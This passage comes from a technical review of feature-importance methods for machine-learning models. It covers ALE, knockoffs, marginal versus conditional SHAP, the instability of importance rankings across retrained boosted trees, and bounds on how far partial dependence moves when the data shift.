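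*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) points out that this works less well when an input correlates with many others. Few rows match on all of them, so the bins have to be wide, and wide bins bring back the extrapolation. The alternative is to model the distribution of input j given the other inputs and draw new values from it. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on an R package, describes a fast sampler that assumes the inputs are jointly normal and a slower one that uses random forests and also handles categorical inputs. In its example, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and only x₁ affects the target. The conditional score correctly shows that x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is known.

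A sampler is only an estimate, but according to *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), either a good sampler or a good model is enough to detect an input that adds nothing. The paper also reports that standard t-tests on these scores are invalid, so a small p-value next to a conditional score may mean little.

Another remedy is to delete the input, train a new model and measure how much the error rises. Both models then predict only for real combinations of inputs. Hooker and Mentch also tried shuffling the column before retraining, which keeps the number of inputs the same and makes the two models easier to compare. On records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high by the standard permutation score of a random forest but low after shuffling and retraining. An analyst who used the standard score to shorten the list of inputs might have kept temperature instead of the year, and Hooker and Mentch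 warn that this could harm later analysis.

In the ten-input simulation, conditional permutation and the retraining methods ranked the inputs the same way, apart from noise. With all of these methods, the scores of x₁ and x₂ fall as their correlation rises, a weakness Raskutti and colleagues found when they left out one input at a time. The most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove or shuffle both inputs together and retrain. A score from retraining may also be a poor guide to how an insurer's existing model uses an input.

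### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence needs a different repair. Averaging the predictions only over real rows in which input j is already close to v is misleading, because the average also picks up the effects of every input that moves with j (Apley, 2016, *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*). With the two identical sensors, this average rises one for one with X₁ even in the model f₀, which uses only X₂.

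Apley therefore averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The accumulated local effect (ALE) of input j is

ALEⱼ(v) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z ] dz − constant

with the integral running from the lowest value of the input up to v. In practice the calculation has four steps:

1. Cut the range of input j into intervals with roughly equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, make two predictions, with input j at the upper and the lower edge of the interval and the other inputs unchanged, and take the difference.
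3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to v, then shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

For a 20-year-old with two years of experience, the two predictions might use one year and three years. They would not use 30.

The variance of the curve can serve as an importance score, but averaging the individual differences hides interactions. Zhu and Apley therefore join the differences into many separate curves, each following similar rows from one interval to the next, and take the variance across all of them. They tested this "path" score on 10,000 simulated rows in which X₂ and X₃ had a correlation of 0.9. They designed the simulation so that X₁ and X₂ mattered equally and X₃ mattered less. All three of their models explained about 97% of the variance. The table gives the square roots of the scores for X₁, X₂ and X₃, in that order.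 For SHAP, the score is the mean of the squared SHAP values.

| Model | Permutation | SHAP | Path ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.31, 2.32, 1.58 | 1.31, 1.34, 1.13 | 1.63, 1.63, 1.14 |
| Boosted trees | 2.29, 2.04, 1.77 | 1.30, 1.20, 1.23 | 1.65, 1.56, 1.17 |
| Random forest | 2.29, 1.87, 2.01 | 1.28, 1.05, 1.37 | 1.69, 1.65, 1.24 |

For the random forest, permutation importance ranks X₃ above X₂, and SHAP ranks it above both other inputs. The path scores rank X₃ last in every model. A smaller test used 100 neural networks trained on samples of 200 rows, with two closely correlated inputs of about equal importance. The most lopsided pair of SHAP scores was 0.689 and 0.005, compared with 0.202 and 0.379 for ALE.

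Accuracy within the range of the data is not always enough for reliable ALE scores, although Zhu and Apley write that it is. In the two-sensor models, the local effect of X₁ is a everywhere, so its ALE score is a², which differs between models that agree on every real row. The result is similar for near copies, where the ALE score of X₁ ranges from 0 to 4 across the models that explained at least 99% of the variance. If the data form a narrow band, a model can be accurate everywhere in the band and still have almost any slope across it. ALE greatly shortens the extrapolation, which is why it did well in these tests, but it can still fail when the correlation is very strong.

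### Knockoffs

Knockoffs have a narrower purpose, which is to identify inputs that carry information about the target that the other inputs lack. *Panning for Gold* (2016) describes a version that works with any model. The analyst builds an artificial copy of each input without looking at the target. Swapping any input with its copy must leave the joint distribution of the inputs and copies unchanged. The analyst then trains a model on the originals and copies together, and subtracts each copy's importance from the original's to get a difference Wⱼ.

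If input j adds nothing, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are flukes. The analyst picks the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of W ≤ −t) / (number of W ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps the inputs with Wⱼ ≥ t. If 20 inputs pass the threshold and one lies below −t, the ratio is 2/20, which meets a limit of q = 0.1. On average, at most a share q of the selected inputs will then be false discoveries.

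This guarantee requires knowing the joint distribution of the inputs, and *Panning for Gold* offers only preliminary simulations of what happens when the analyst gets that distribution wrong. The method also produces a list of inputs, not a score for a model already in use. If two sensors are identical, a faithful copy of either one has the same values as the sensor, so each difference is zero on average and the method has no power to select either sensor.

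### The proposals of 2026

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that several of these remedies still produce unrealistic rows. An earlier method from Fisher and colleagues predicts input j from the other inputs, shuffles the prediction errors among the rows and adds them back to the predictions. With two uniform inputs correlated at 0.95, some of the resulting points fall outside the range of the data.

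Their first proposal replaces each value with the bell-curve value of the same rank before shuffling. On that scale, they predict input j from the other inputs, shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and convert the results to the original units. The new values always stay within the observed range. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes how the inputs depend on each other. The second proposal generates knockoffs on the transformed scale. The third builds two scores from the small differences used in ALE, one from the squared differences and one from the squared slopes.

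They tested all of these on Hooker and Mentch's ten-input formula, but judged them against a different target, the conditional score of the true formula. For x₁ and x₂, this score falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. The first two proposals came close to the target for the linear model and the neural network, each of which explained about 99% of the variance. Results varied more for the random forest, which explained 85%. Ordinary shuffling inflated the scores of x₁ and x₂ only in the forest, so the inflation that Hooker and Mentch saw in neural networks doesn't occur in every network.

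Of the two ALE-based scores, the one built from squared differences was far from the target in both size and ranking. This is partly because it squares the change across each interval without accumulating the changes, so for a smooth model the score shrinks towards zero as the intervals get narrower. The score built from squared slopes gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, which matches the coefficients but not the conditional target.

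Extrapolation distorted the scores much more on the Boston Housing data, which cover 506 areas. A linear regression with pairwise interactions was the most accurate of three models, explaining about 92% of the variance in test data. Under ordinary shuffling, its highest-scoring feature was ZN, a measure of residential zoning, at about 220. The variance of house values is only 84, so shuffling this one column made the model far less accurate than always predicting the average. The first proposal reduced ZN's score to 0.72, while knockoffs reduced it only to 54. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the two corrections target the same quantity if the copula assumption holds and the model predicts perfectly, so a gap this wide suggests that at least one condition fails badly here.

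SHAP values for the same regression were no better. House 63 had a value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, but the SHAP value for its property tax rate was 448. The calculation used constructed rows for which the model predicted values as low as −1,000. The random forest was the least accurate of the three models, at about 80%, but its scores changed much less under the restrictions.

### True to the model or true to the data

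Conditional scores can rank an input below one with half its effect on the prediction. In the ten-input formula at a correlation of 0.9, x₁ has a coefficient of 1 and a conditional score of 0.033, while x₇ has a coefficient of 0.5 and a score of 0.044. Zhu and Apley give the general rule for a linear model with standardised inputs. If an input has coefficient β and a correlation of ρ with one other input, its conditional permutation score is 2β²(1 − ρ²), which goes to zero as ρ approaches 1. They consider this as serious a fault as extrapolation.

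Conditional SHAP values also have the opposite fault of crediting inputs that the model does not use, as they did with body mass index in a mortality model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how this happens with the model f = x₁ and two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. With nothing revealed, the average prediction is 0.5. In a row where both inputs are 1, revealing x₂ shows that x₁ is 1, so the conditional average rises to 1. x₂ therefore adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, and its SHAP value is the average of the two, 0.25, the same as that of x₁. With marginal SHAP values, x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets the full 0.5. Conditional permutation importance does not have this problem, because changing a column that the model does not use cannot change its predictions.

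Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that the marginal version is the right one. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between age, experience and accidents in the world. To learn what one input does, we should set it by hand and leave the others as they were, and the marginal average describes that experiment. In their numerical test on linear models, marginal SHAP values come closer to the correct answer, but this adds little to the argument because they define the correct answer as the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which is the formula for the marginal value.

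Chen and colleagues summarize researchers' positions on the two versions. Datta and colleagues (2016) and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) also endorse the marginal version, while Aas and colleagues (2019) and Frye and colleagues (2019) use the conditional one. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP values in 2017, defined them conditionally but computed them marginally as an approximation. Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider the existence of two versions an irreconcilable problem for the whole approach. The argument for conditional values is that marginal values require impossible rows, and the figure of 448 for house 63 shows that this is a practical concern.

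Chen and colleagues say the choice depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit a rejected borrower who wants to know what the lender's formula responded to. Conditional values are "true to the data" and suit a biologist looking for genes worth testing. Giving importance to an unused input can even help an auditor, since it may reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive characteristic its developers left out.

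This division of labour seems right to us, but marginal scores can still mislead. They answer the borrower's question only if the model's predictions for unrealistic rows matter in themselves, as when one of two sensors might fail. For discovery, changing the model can also be a faster alternative to conditional values. In the gene-expression study, Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated inputs. Marginal values then recovered about as many of the true genes as conditional values had. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation had taken six hours.

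A third approach uses knowledge of how the inputs affect each other. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) measures how the prediction would change if we intervened on an input and let its real effects follow, and it separates direct from indirect contributions. Suppose the room temperature X₁ determines the thermometer reading X₂. For the model f₀ = X₂, warming the room changes the reading and therefore the prediction. The two inputs share the credit equally, and all of the temperature's share is indirect. For f₁ = X₁, warming the thermometer with a thumb doesn't change the prediction, so the temperature gets all the credit. Conditional Shapley values would split the credit equally in both cases. The causal method requires someone to supply a causal diagram, and a wrong arrow in it changes the scores.

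The versions agree when the inputs are independent, so Chen and colleagues suggest recoding correlated inputs into independent factors. But after recoding the two sensors as an average and a difference, an engineer can no longer tell from the scores which sensor the model depends on.

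## Retraining: when the top feature changes with the random seed

Many training algorithms make random choices, such as which rows each tree gets to see, so a new random seed produces a different model with about the same accuracy. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 boosted-tree models to tell malignant from benign breast tumours, and ranked the 30 inputs of each model by global SHAP importance. Two of the inputs, the perimeter and the area of the largest cell nuclei in a sample, have a correlation of 0.98. Either one was about equally likely to rank above the other, with a flip rate of 48%.

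The paper measures flips in two ways, so its figures are not always comparable. One measure is the share of models in the minority, which can't exceed 50%. The other is the share of model pairs that disagree. If 45 of 50 models rank perimeter above area, the first measure is 10% and the second is 18%.

### One ranking for every model

Let φⱼ(f) be the importance of input j in model f. In the paper's terms, a ranking is faithful to f if it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f). It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair of inputs.

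Suppose the order of importance of features j and k differs between two models, so that φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) but φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). A complete ranking must place one feature above the other. If it places j above k, stability requires the same order for both models, but faithfulness to f′ requires k above j. If it places k above j, it is unfaithful to f for the same reason. Therefore, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

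Caraker and colleagues verified this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem assumes only that two such models exist for each pair of correlated inputs, and nothing about how models learn. They call this premise the Rashomon property, after the Rashomon set, although the formal version doesn't mention accuracy.

An obvious objection is that the theorem adds little to its premise, because if two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single order can match both. An appendix to the paper also calls this version of the problem "trivially impossible".

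The definitions also don't quite fit the paper's slogan, "pick two". A ranking that is faithful to both models must place j above k and k above j, which is a contradiction, so the proof doesn't need completeness. Giving up completeness doesn't make such a ranking possible, because a tie between j and k is unfaithful to both models. The slogan makes sense only under a weaker definition, where a faithful ranking may leave a pair tied but never contradicts the model.

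The paper uses a symmetry argument to show when equally accurate models rank features differently. Suppose that swapping two columns leaves the joint distribution of the inputs and the target unchanged. Then the models 0.7X₁ + 0.3X₂ and 0.3X₁ + 0.7X₂ have the same expected error but rank the two features in opposite order. The same holds for any model that gives the two inputs unequal scores, provided the model class also contains the version with those inputs swapped.

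This argument holds even when two inputs with equal effects are independent. Correlation matters because it lets the disagreement persist when the effects differ. In one simulation, two inputs with coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9 never changed order at a correlation of 0.5, but their order flipped 48% of the time at a correlation of 0.9. A finer sweep in the same paper found no flips for the same coefficients and a correlation of 0.9, so it is unclear how far apart the coefficients must be for the order to stay the same.

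Correlated features don't make the ranking unstable unless they are also similarly important. In a set of 32,581 loans from LendingClub, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and the paper found no unstable pairs.

### Why boosting favours one input of a pair

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, and each new tree fits the errors that the earlier ones left. If the first tree splits on perimeter, it uses up part of the signal that perimeter and area share. With both inputs standardised, the part of area that perimeter doesn't predict has a variance of 1 − ρ², where ρ is their correlation. Caraker and colleagues assume that perimeter keeps its full pull in later rounds, while area competes with only this remainder. Over T trees, the two inputs then receive

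perimeter: T / (2 − ρ²) splits

area: (1 − ρ²)T / (2 − ρ²) splits

With 100 trees and a correlation ρ of 0.9, perimeter gets 84 splits and area gets 16. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, perimeter's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times area's, or about 5.3 times as large.

Lean also verifies this ratio, but only by assuming nine added axioms, including the split counts above. The proof therefore checks the algebra, not whether real trees behave this way, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. If the target is the sum of the two standardised inputs and the first tree splits on perimeter, the same split on area would reduce the remaining errors more than repeating the split on perimeter, so the second tree may well split on area.

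When inputs are highly correlated, the measured ratios are much lower than the formula predicts. These ratios come from the paper's split counts in XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, with 100 trees, 2,000 simulated rows and groups of five correlated inputs.

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Trees of depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
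| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

The paper's correction replaces ρ² with αρ², where α is the share of an input's signal that one tree captures. One split at the median of a normally distributed variable captures 2/π of its variance, or about 64%. With this α, the predicted ratio at a correlation of 0.9 is 2.1, close to the measured 1.99 for trees with a single split. The correction works less well for deeper trees. At depth 6, the best fit predicts a ratio of 1.06 at a correlation of 0.3, but the measured ratio is 1.65. Much of the imbalance in deep trees seems to have little to do with correlation.

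Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give better evidence for the mechanism in a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. They varied the number of trees in a single boosted model and kept everything else fixed. Within a group of five equally important inputs, the top input's share of the importance grew steadily with the number of trees. When they instead averaged independent models with the same total number of trees, the share stayed flat.

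They also trained one very large model of about 15,000 trees. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.938 between runs, compared with 0.958 for the best of 30 tuned models. The effect of correlated inputs on sequential training can't explain all of this gap, because the large model's rankings were also less consistent when the inputs were uncorrelated (0.955 against 0.972). The large model's prediction error was also about 20% higher, so the two models were not equally accurate.

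Other model classes divide the credit differently. In Caraker and colleagues' analysis, the lasso keeps one input from each correlated group and sets the other coefficients to zero, which makes the ratio infinite. Their claim that this happens for any positive correlation is too strong, because a lasso with a light penalty will often keep two moderately correlated inputs that both matter.

Random forests are at the other extreme. Each tree trains independently, so no input gains an advantage from having come first, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The paper's argument for this is informal and untested. Even when the ratio is near 1, two nearly equal scores can still swap places, but a reader who looks at the scores will see that the difference is tiny.

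### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets, most of them from a standard benchmark suite. Each model had 50 trees of depth 4, and each tree used 80% of the rows and 80% of the inputs. They computed global SHAP importance on up to 500 fixed rows and checked every pair of inputs whose correlation was above 0.5 or below -0.5.

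A dataset counted as unstable if at least one of these pairs had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models ranked the pair against the majority. By this rule, 52 of the 77 datasets were unstable (68%, 95% confidence interval 56% to 77%). The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among the rest. In a repeat of the analysis on eight datasets with three different tree settings, between four and six of the eight were unstable under each setting.

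The paper's introduction says that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey didn't measure that. The two features that swap places could be at the bottom of the ranking, where their order matters little.

The paper also calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because retraining only 20 models often fails to reveal an unstable pair. If each retrained model has a 10% chance of reversing a pair, the probability that at least three of the 20 reverse it, which is the survey's power, is only 32%. The power is about 60% when the chance of a reversal is 15%, and 79% when it is 20%.

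But the rule can also overcount unstable datasets, because one pair is enough to mark a whole dataset as unstable. A pair with a true flip rate of only 5% still exceeds the threshold 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 30 such pairs would have a 90% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs flipped independently. This may explain part of the jump among datasets with many inputs. It seems safer to read 68% as a rough estimate than as a minimum.

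### What counts as retraining

On the tumour data, each seed also drew a new split between training and test rows, and 162 of the 435 pairs of inputs had flip rates above 10%. When both sets of rows were fixed and only the seed changed, the number fell to 102.

For some models, the seed has no effect. XGBoost is deterministic when every tree is trained on all the rows and inputs, so all 50 models trained that way gave identical rankings. Those are XGBoost's default settings, although the paper gives the default share of rows as 80%. The paper's short code example changes only the seed, so it would train 25 identical models and show no change in the rankings. This kind of test can reveal unstable rankings only if the analyst turns on random sampling of rows or inputs, or retrains on different rows.

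The problem also occurs with permutation importance and with neural networks. In one comparison on the tumour data, 41% of pairs were unstable under global SHAP importance and 91% under permutation importance. Nearly all the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation. With neural networks, 87% of pairs had unstable SHAP rankings.

### Testing a pair of inputs

To test whether a pair has a reliable order, an analyst trains M models with different seeds and records the difference between the two importance scores in each. The test statistic is

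Z = |average difference| / (σ / √M)

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between models. If Z is below 1.96, the paper advises reporting the two inputs as tied.

Suppose that across five retrained credit models, income's importance score exceeds that of the debt-to-income ratio by an average of 0.005, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.02. Then Z = 0.005/(0.02/√5) ≈ 0.56, which is too small for the analyst to claim that income matters more.

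A pair that passes the test can still flip often. The test checks whether the average lead differs from zero, while the flip rate depends on how often a single model reverses the order. The paper approximates the flip rate as Φ(−Z/√M), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. At Z = 1.96, this gives 19% with five models and 35% with 25. The paper also states that pairs above the threshold have flip rates of about 2.5% or less, but that figure omits the division by √M. An analyst who wants to know how often the order changes should report the flip rate next to Z.

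Caraker and colleagues also offer a check that takes less computation because it needs only one model. It compares how many trees split on each input. On the tumour data, they report that 94% of the pairs of inputs it flagged were unstable, but a later comparison on the same data puts the figure at 26%. The check also missed almost three quarters of the unstable pairs, so finding no unstable pairs with it is weak evidence that the ranking is stable.

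### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy is to train many models and average their importance scores. In the companion paper, this method, called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains 200 models with varied settings, keeps those with nearly the best accuracy, picks up to 30 that use the inputs differently, and averages their SHAP values. Caraker and colleagues found that plain averaging over 30 random seeds gave equally repeatable rankings, so most of these steps are unnecessary for stability.

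A further experiment crossed seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds to measure how much of the variation averaging removes. Inputs in the same group had a correlation of 0.9. For a single tuned model, the choice of model accounted for 40.6% of the variation in importance scores and the data sample for 37.6%. With DASH, the variation due to the choice of model fell by 86%. Most of the remaining variation came from the data sample, so adding more seeds can't remove it.

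The number of models needed depends on how close the two inputs are. Let Δ be the true average lead of one input over the other. The average of M models has a standard deviation of σ/√M, so it puts the pair in the wrong order with probability Φ(−Δ√M/σ). To keep this at or below 5%, Δ√M/σ must be at least 1.645, which gives

M = 2.71σ² / Δ²

For the credit example, σ = 0.02 and Δ = 0.005, so M = 2.71 × 0.0004/0.000025 = 43.4, which rounds up to 44 models. A single model would get the order wrong about 40% of the time. Two analysts who each average their own 44 models will still disagree about 9% of the time, because either one can be wrong.

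The paper suggests estimating σ and Δ from five pilot models, which is too few for a pair this close. With five models, the standard error of the average lead is 0.02/√5, or about 0.009, almost twice the lead. The analyst needs 11 models if the true lead is 0.01, but 174 if it is 0.0025.

Caraker and colleagues say that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1%, but this comes from one set of simulated data. In another simulation at a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. The perimeter and area of the tumour nuclei were much harder to separate:

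| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 44.8% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

The zero in the last column is probably an artefact. The study had only 50 models, so there is only one average of all 50 and nothing to compare it with. For this pair, Δ/σ is about 0.15, and the formula gives a 14% chance that an average of 50 models puts the pair in the wrong order. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 120 models.

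If two inputs are equally important, averaging over more models will not give them a stable order. Their averages move closer together, but one is nearly always slightly higher, and chance determines which one. The paper's theory avoids this by assuming a balanced set of models, in which each input in a group comes first equally often and the averages tie exactly. A random set of seeds is rarely balanced, so in practice the analyst has to declare the inputs tied.

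### Whether the average describes the deployed model

Importance scores averaged over many models may be wrong for the model a company deploys. For the two identical sensors, averaging over random starting coefficients gives both sensors equal importance, even if the deployed model uses only the second.

Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has its own reproducible ranking. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend showing that model's SHAP values with a warning about instability, alongside the average. This seems right, because the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce rather than the specific model being debugged. The average suits a scientist who wants a finding that holds after retraining.

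A company can make the explanation both repeatable and true of the deployed model by deploying an average of many models. If it averages the predictions of 44 models, the SHAP value of an input in the combined model is exactly the average of its SHAP values in the 44 models, as long as the background sample is the same. However, every prediction then requires running all 44 models.

For this to work, the analyst must average each row's signed SHAP values across models before taking absolute values. The companion paper does so, but *The Attribution Impossibility* takes absolute values first, which can give different results. For example, the sensor models 3X₁ − 2X₂ and −X₁ + 2X₂ average to X₁, so the second sensor should score zero. If the analyst takes absolute values first, both sensors get the same score.

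### Noise within one model

Importance rankings can also change when the model stays the same. Most SHAP software estimates its values from a random sample of input combinations, and a global score is computed from a limited number of rows. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) develops tests for this kind of noise.

Their method treats each importance score as an average of many random draws, with a standard error that the analyst can estimate. It then tests whether the input in first place really has the highest true score. An ordinary test would be too generous, because the input in first place may owe its position to luck, so the method allows for the fact that the data picked the winner. If the runner-up is the most serious rival, the test comes down to

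(φ₁ − φ₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) > 1.96

for a 5% error rate, where s is the standard deviation of a single draw and n is the number of draws. If first place passes, the method tests second place against everything below it, and continues down the ranking until a test fails.

The test was applied to neural networks on five datasets, and 30 individual cases from each were explained 50 times. The error rates stayed within the chosen limits. On the German Credit data, the test could not confirm even the top-ranked input for more than a quarter of the cases at the 5% level. An earlier method by Neuhof and Benjamini, which corrects for every pairwise comparison, tended to confirm fewer ranks.

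More computation can fix this problem. If two scores differ by 0.01 and a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.1 for each, the formula gives about 770 draws per input. Goldwasser and Hooker use this calculation to run more draws for the inputs whose order is in doubt, instead of the same number for every input.

Drawing more samples to compute the scores does not reduce the instability caused by retraining. Caraker and colleagues measured the two sources of instability separately on the tumour data. They explained one fixed neural network 20 times, with a new background sample of 50 rows each time, and found that 11% of feature pairs were unstable. With 200 background rows, this fell to 4%. When they retrained the network 20 times instead, 87% of pairs were unstable. Perimeter and area never swapped places in the fixed network, but their flip rate across the retrained networks was 40%.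 A ranking can therefore be statistically significant for one model and still change when the model is retrained with a different seed.

Even exact SHAP values for a fixed model can mislead a user about how it behaves. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and which treat the parts of an additive model separately. For flexible model classes, they prove that a user who sees only such scores may do no better than guessing whether raising an input would raise or lower the prediction. With a single input, the SHAP value is f(x) minus the average of f, and a model can have any slope at x without changing that difference. Unlike the retraining result, which concerns the order of inputs across several models, this theorem concerns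 the local behaviour of one. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a proof that no method can have both properties, but SHAP does. To find out how a prediction responds to an input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and running the model again.

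## Partial dependence when the evaluation data or the model shifts

Partial dependence changes an input and runs the model again, which is the direct approach that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. It then averages the predictions over the rows of data, so the resulting curve depends on those rows as well as on the model. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) derive limits on how far the curve can move when the data or the model changes, in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*.

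### A model that compares two signs

Their example is a fixed model that outputs 1 if its two inputs have the same sign and 0 otherwise. At x₁ = 1 it outputs 1 whenever x₂ is positive, so the partial dependence there is the share of rows with a positive x₂. That share is 0.5 if x₂ is uniform between −1 and 1, and 0.75 if x₂ is uniform between −1 and 3.

For x₂ uniform between a and b, with a < 0 < b, the value is b/(b − a) when x₁ is positive and −a/(b − a) when x₁ is negative. (The paper's formula for negative x₁ omits the minus sign, which would make the probability negative.) The curve for x₁ is flat at 0.5 on the first sample, as if the model ignored x₁, but jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 on the second.

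The importance scores move too. Suppose the target follows the same rule, so the model makes no errors on either sample, and suppose x₁ is independent of x₂ and positive half the time. For large samples, with each sample serving as its own SHAP background, the scores are:

| Score | x₁, first sample | x₂, first sample | x₁, second sample | x₂, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the partial dependence curve | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
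| Permutation importance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Global SHAP importance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The inputs tie on every importance score in the first sample, but x₁ ranks first on every score in the second. The permutation importance of x₂ falls because more rows in the second sample have a positive x₂, so shuffling x₂ changes its sign in fewer rows.

The curve for x₁ changes shape only because the model has an interaction between the two inputs. In a model of the form g(x₁) + h(x₂), a new distribution of x₂ would only shift the curve for x₁ up or down by a constant.

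### How far new data can move the curve

The bound uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is half the area between their density curves:

d(p, p′) = ½ ∫ |p(z) − p′(z)| dz

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let p and p′ be the old and new distributions of all the inputs except the one on the curve, and assume that no prediction is larger than B in absolute value. Then at any value v,

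|PD(v; p) − PD(v; p′)| ≤ 2B · d(p, p′)

The proof starts from the difference between the two curves at v, which is ∫ f(v, z)[p(z) − p′(z)] dz. Its absolute value is at most ∫ |f(v, z)| · |p(z) − p′(z)| dz, which is at most B ∫ |p(z) − p′(z)| dz. The last expression equals 2B · d(p, p′).

In the example, the density of x₂ is ½ between −1 and 1 on the first sample and ¼ between −1 and 3 on the second. The two densities differ by ¼ over a length of 4, so the area between them is 1 and the distance is 0.5. With B = 1, the bound on the change is 1. This is uninformative, because a curve that starts at 0.5 and must stay between 0 and 1 cannot move by more than 0.5. The paper adds this cap to the bound. The actual change is 0.25.

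For predictions between 0 and 1, we can halve the bound. Both densities integrate to 1, so subtracting ½ from every prediction doesn't change the difference between the curves, but it reduces B to ½. The bound then equals the distance, which is 0.5 in the example. A different model reaches this bound. It outputs 1 when x₂ is above 1 and 0 otherwise, so its partial dependence is 0 on the first sample and 0.5 on the second. To get a tighter bound, we would need to know more about the model than its range.

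The bound becomes too loose to help when many inputs shift a little. If two populations differ by 0.2 standard deviations in the mean of one normally distributed input, the distance between them is 0.08. If they differ by that much in each of 22 independent inputs, the distance is 0.36, and the paper's bound of 0.72 is again above the cap for a curve at 0.5. The distance also counts shifts in inputs that the model hardly uses.

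The distance is hard to measure. Two samples of continuous measurements with no row in common are at a distance of 1, however similar they look, unless the analyst first smooths them into densities. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that their own numerical estimates of the distance are prone to error. An analyst who already has both samples should compute both curves instead of using the bound, which is meant for someone who wants a guarantee before the new data arrive.

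### Accumulated local effects and changed models

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which add up small changes in the prediction along an input's range, need a different assumption. The model must be smooth enough that its prediction never changes by more than L times the distance between two rows. Let m be the lowest value of the input. Before centring, the ALE curve at v can then move by at most

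2L · (v − m) · max over z of d(p_z, p′_z)

where p_z and p′_z are the old and new distributions of the other inputs among rows in which this input equals z. The limit grows with v because the changes accumulate along the curve.

The assumption excludes the same-sign model, decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, because their predictions jump. For steep models that meet it, the limit can be far larger than the ALE curve's actual movement. Suppose a smoothed version of the same-sign model goes from 0 to 1 as x₁ goes from −0.05 to 0.05. Its slope there is 10, so L is at least 10. If x₁ starts at −1, the limit at x₁ = 1 is at least 2 × 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 20, while the ALE curve moves by 0.5.

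If the data stay the same and the model changes from f to f′, partial dependence can change by at most the largest difference between f and f′ on any combination of inputs, including impossible ones. The ALE curve can change by at most (v − m) times the largest difference between the two models' slopes with respect to the plotted input, if those slopes exist.

None of these bounds depends on accuracy. Two sensor models fₐ with different values of a agree on every real row, but the difference between them grows without limit as x₁ and x₂ move apart, so the bound for partial dependence is infinite. The bound for ALE is exact here because the slopes differ by the same amount everywhere. The bounds are more useful for a small change to a single model. If a company rounds a network's weights to save memory and no prediction can change by more than 0.01, no partial dependence curve can move by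 more than 0.01 either.

### Random noise against a deliberate search

Baniecki and colleagues tested how far partial dependence curves move in practice, using neural networks from OpenXAI, a public benchmark. To test the effect of changed data, they used three datasets with only continuous inputs.

| Dataset | Rows | Inputs | Network accuracy | Logistic regression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
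| HELOC (repayment of credit) | 9,871 | 23 | 74% | 72% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 768 | 9 | 77% | 66% |
| Synthetic | 5,000 | 20 | 92% | 83% |

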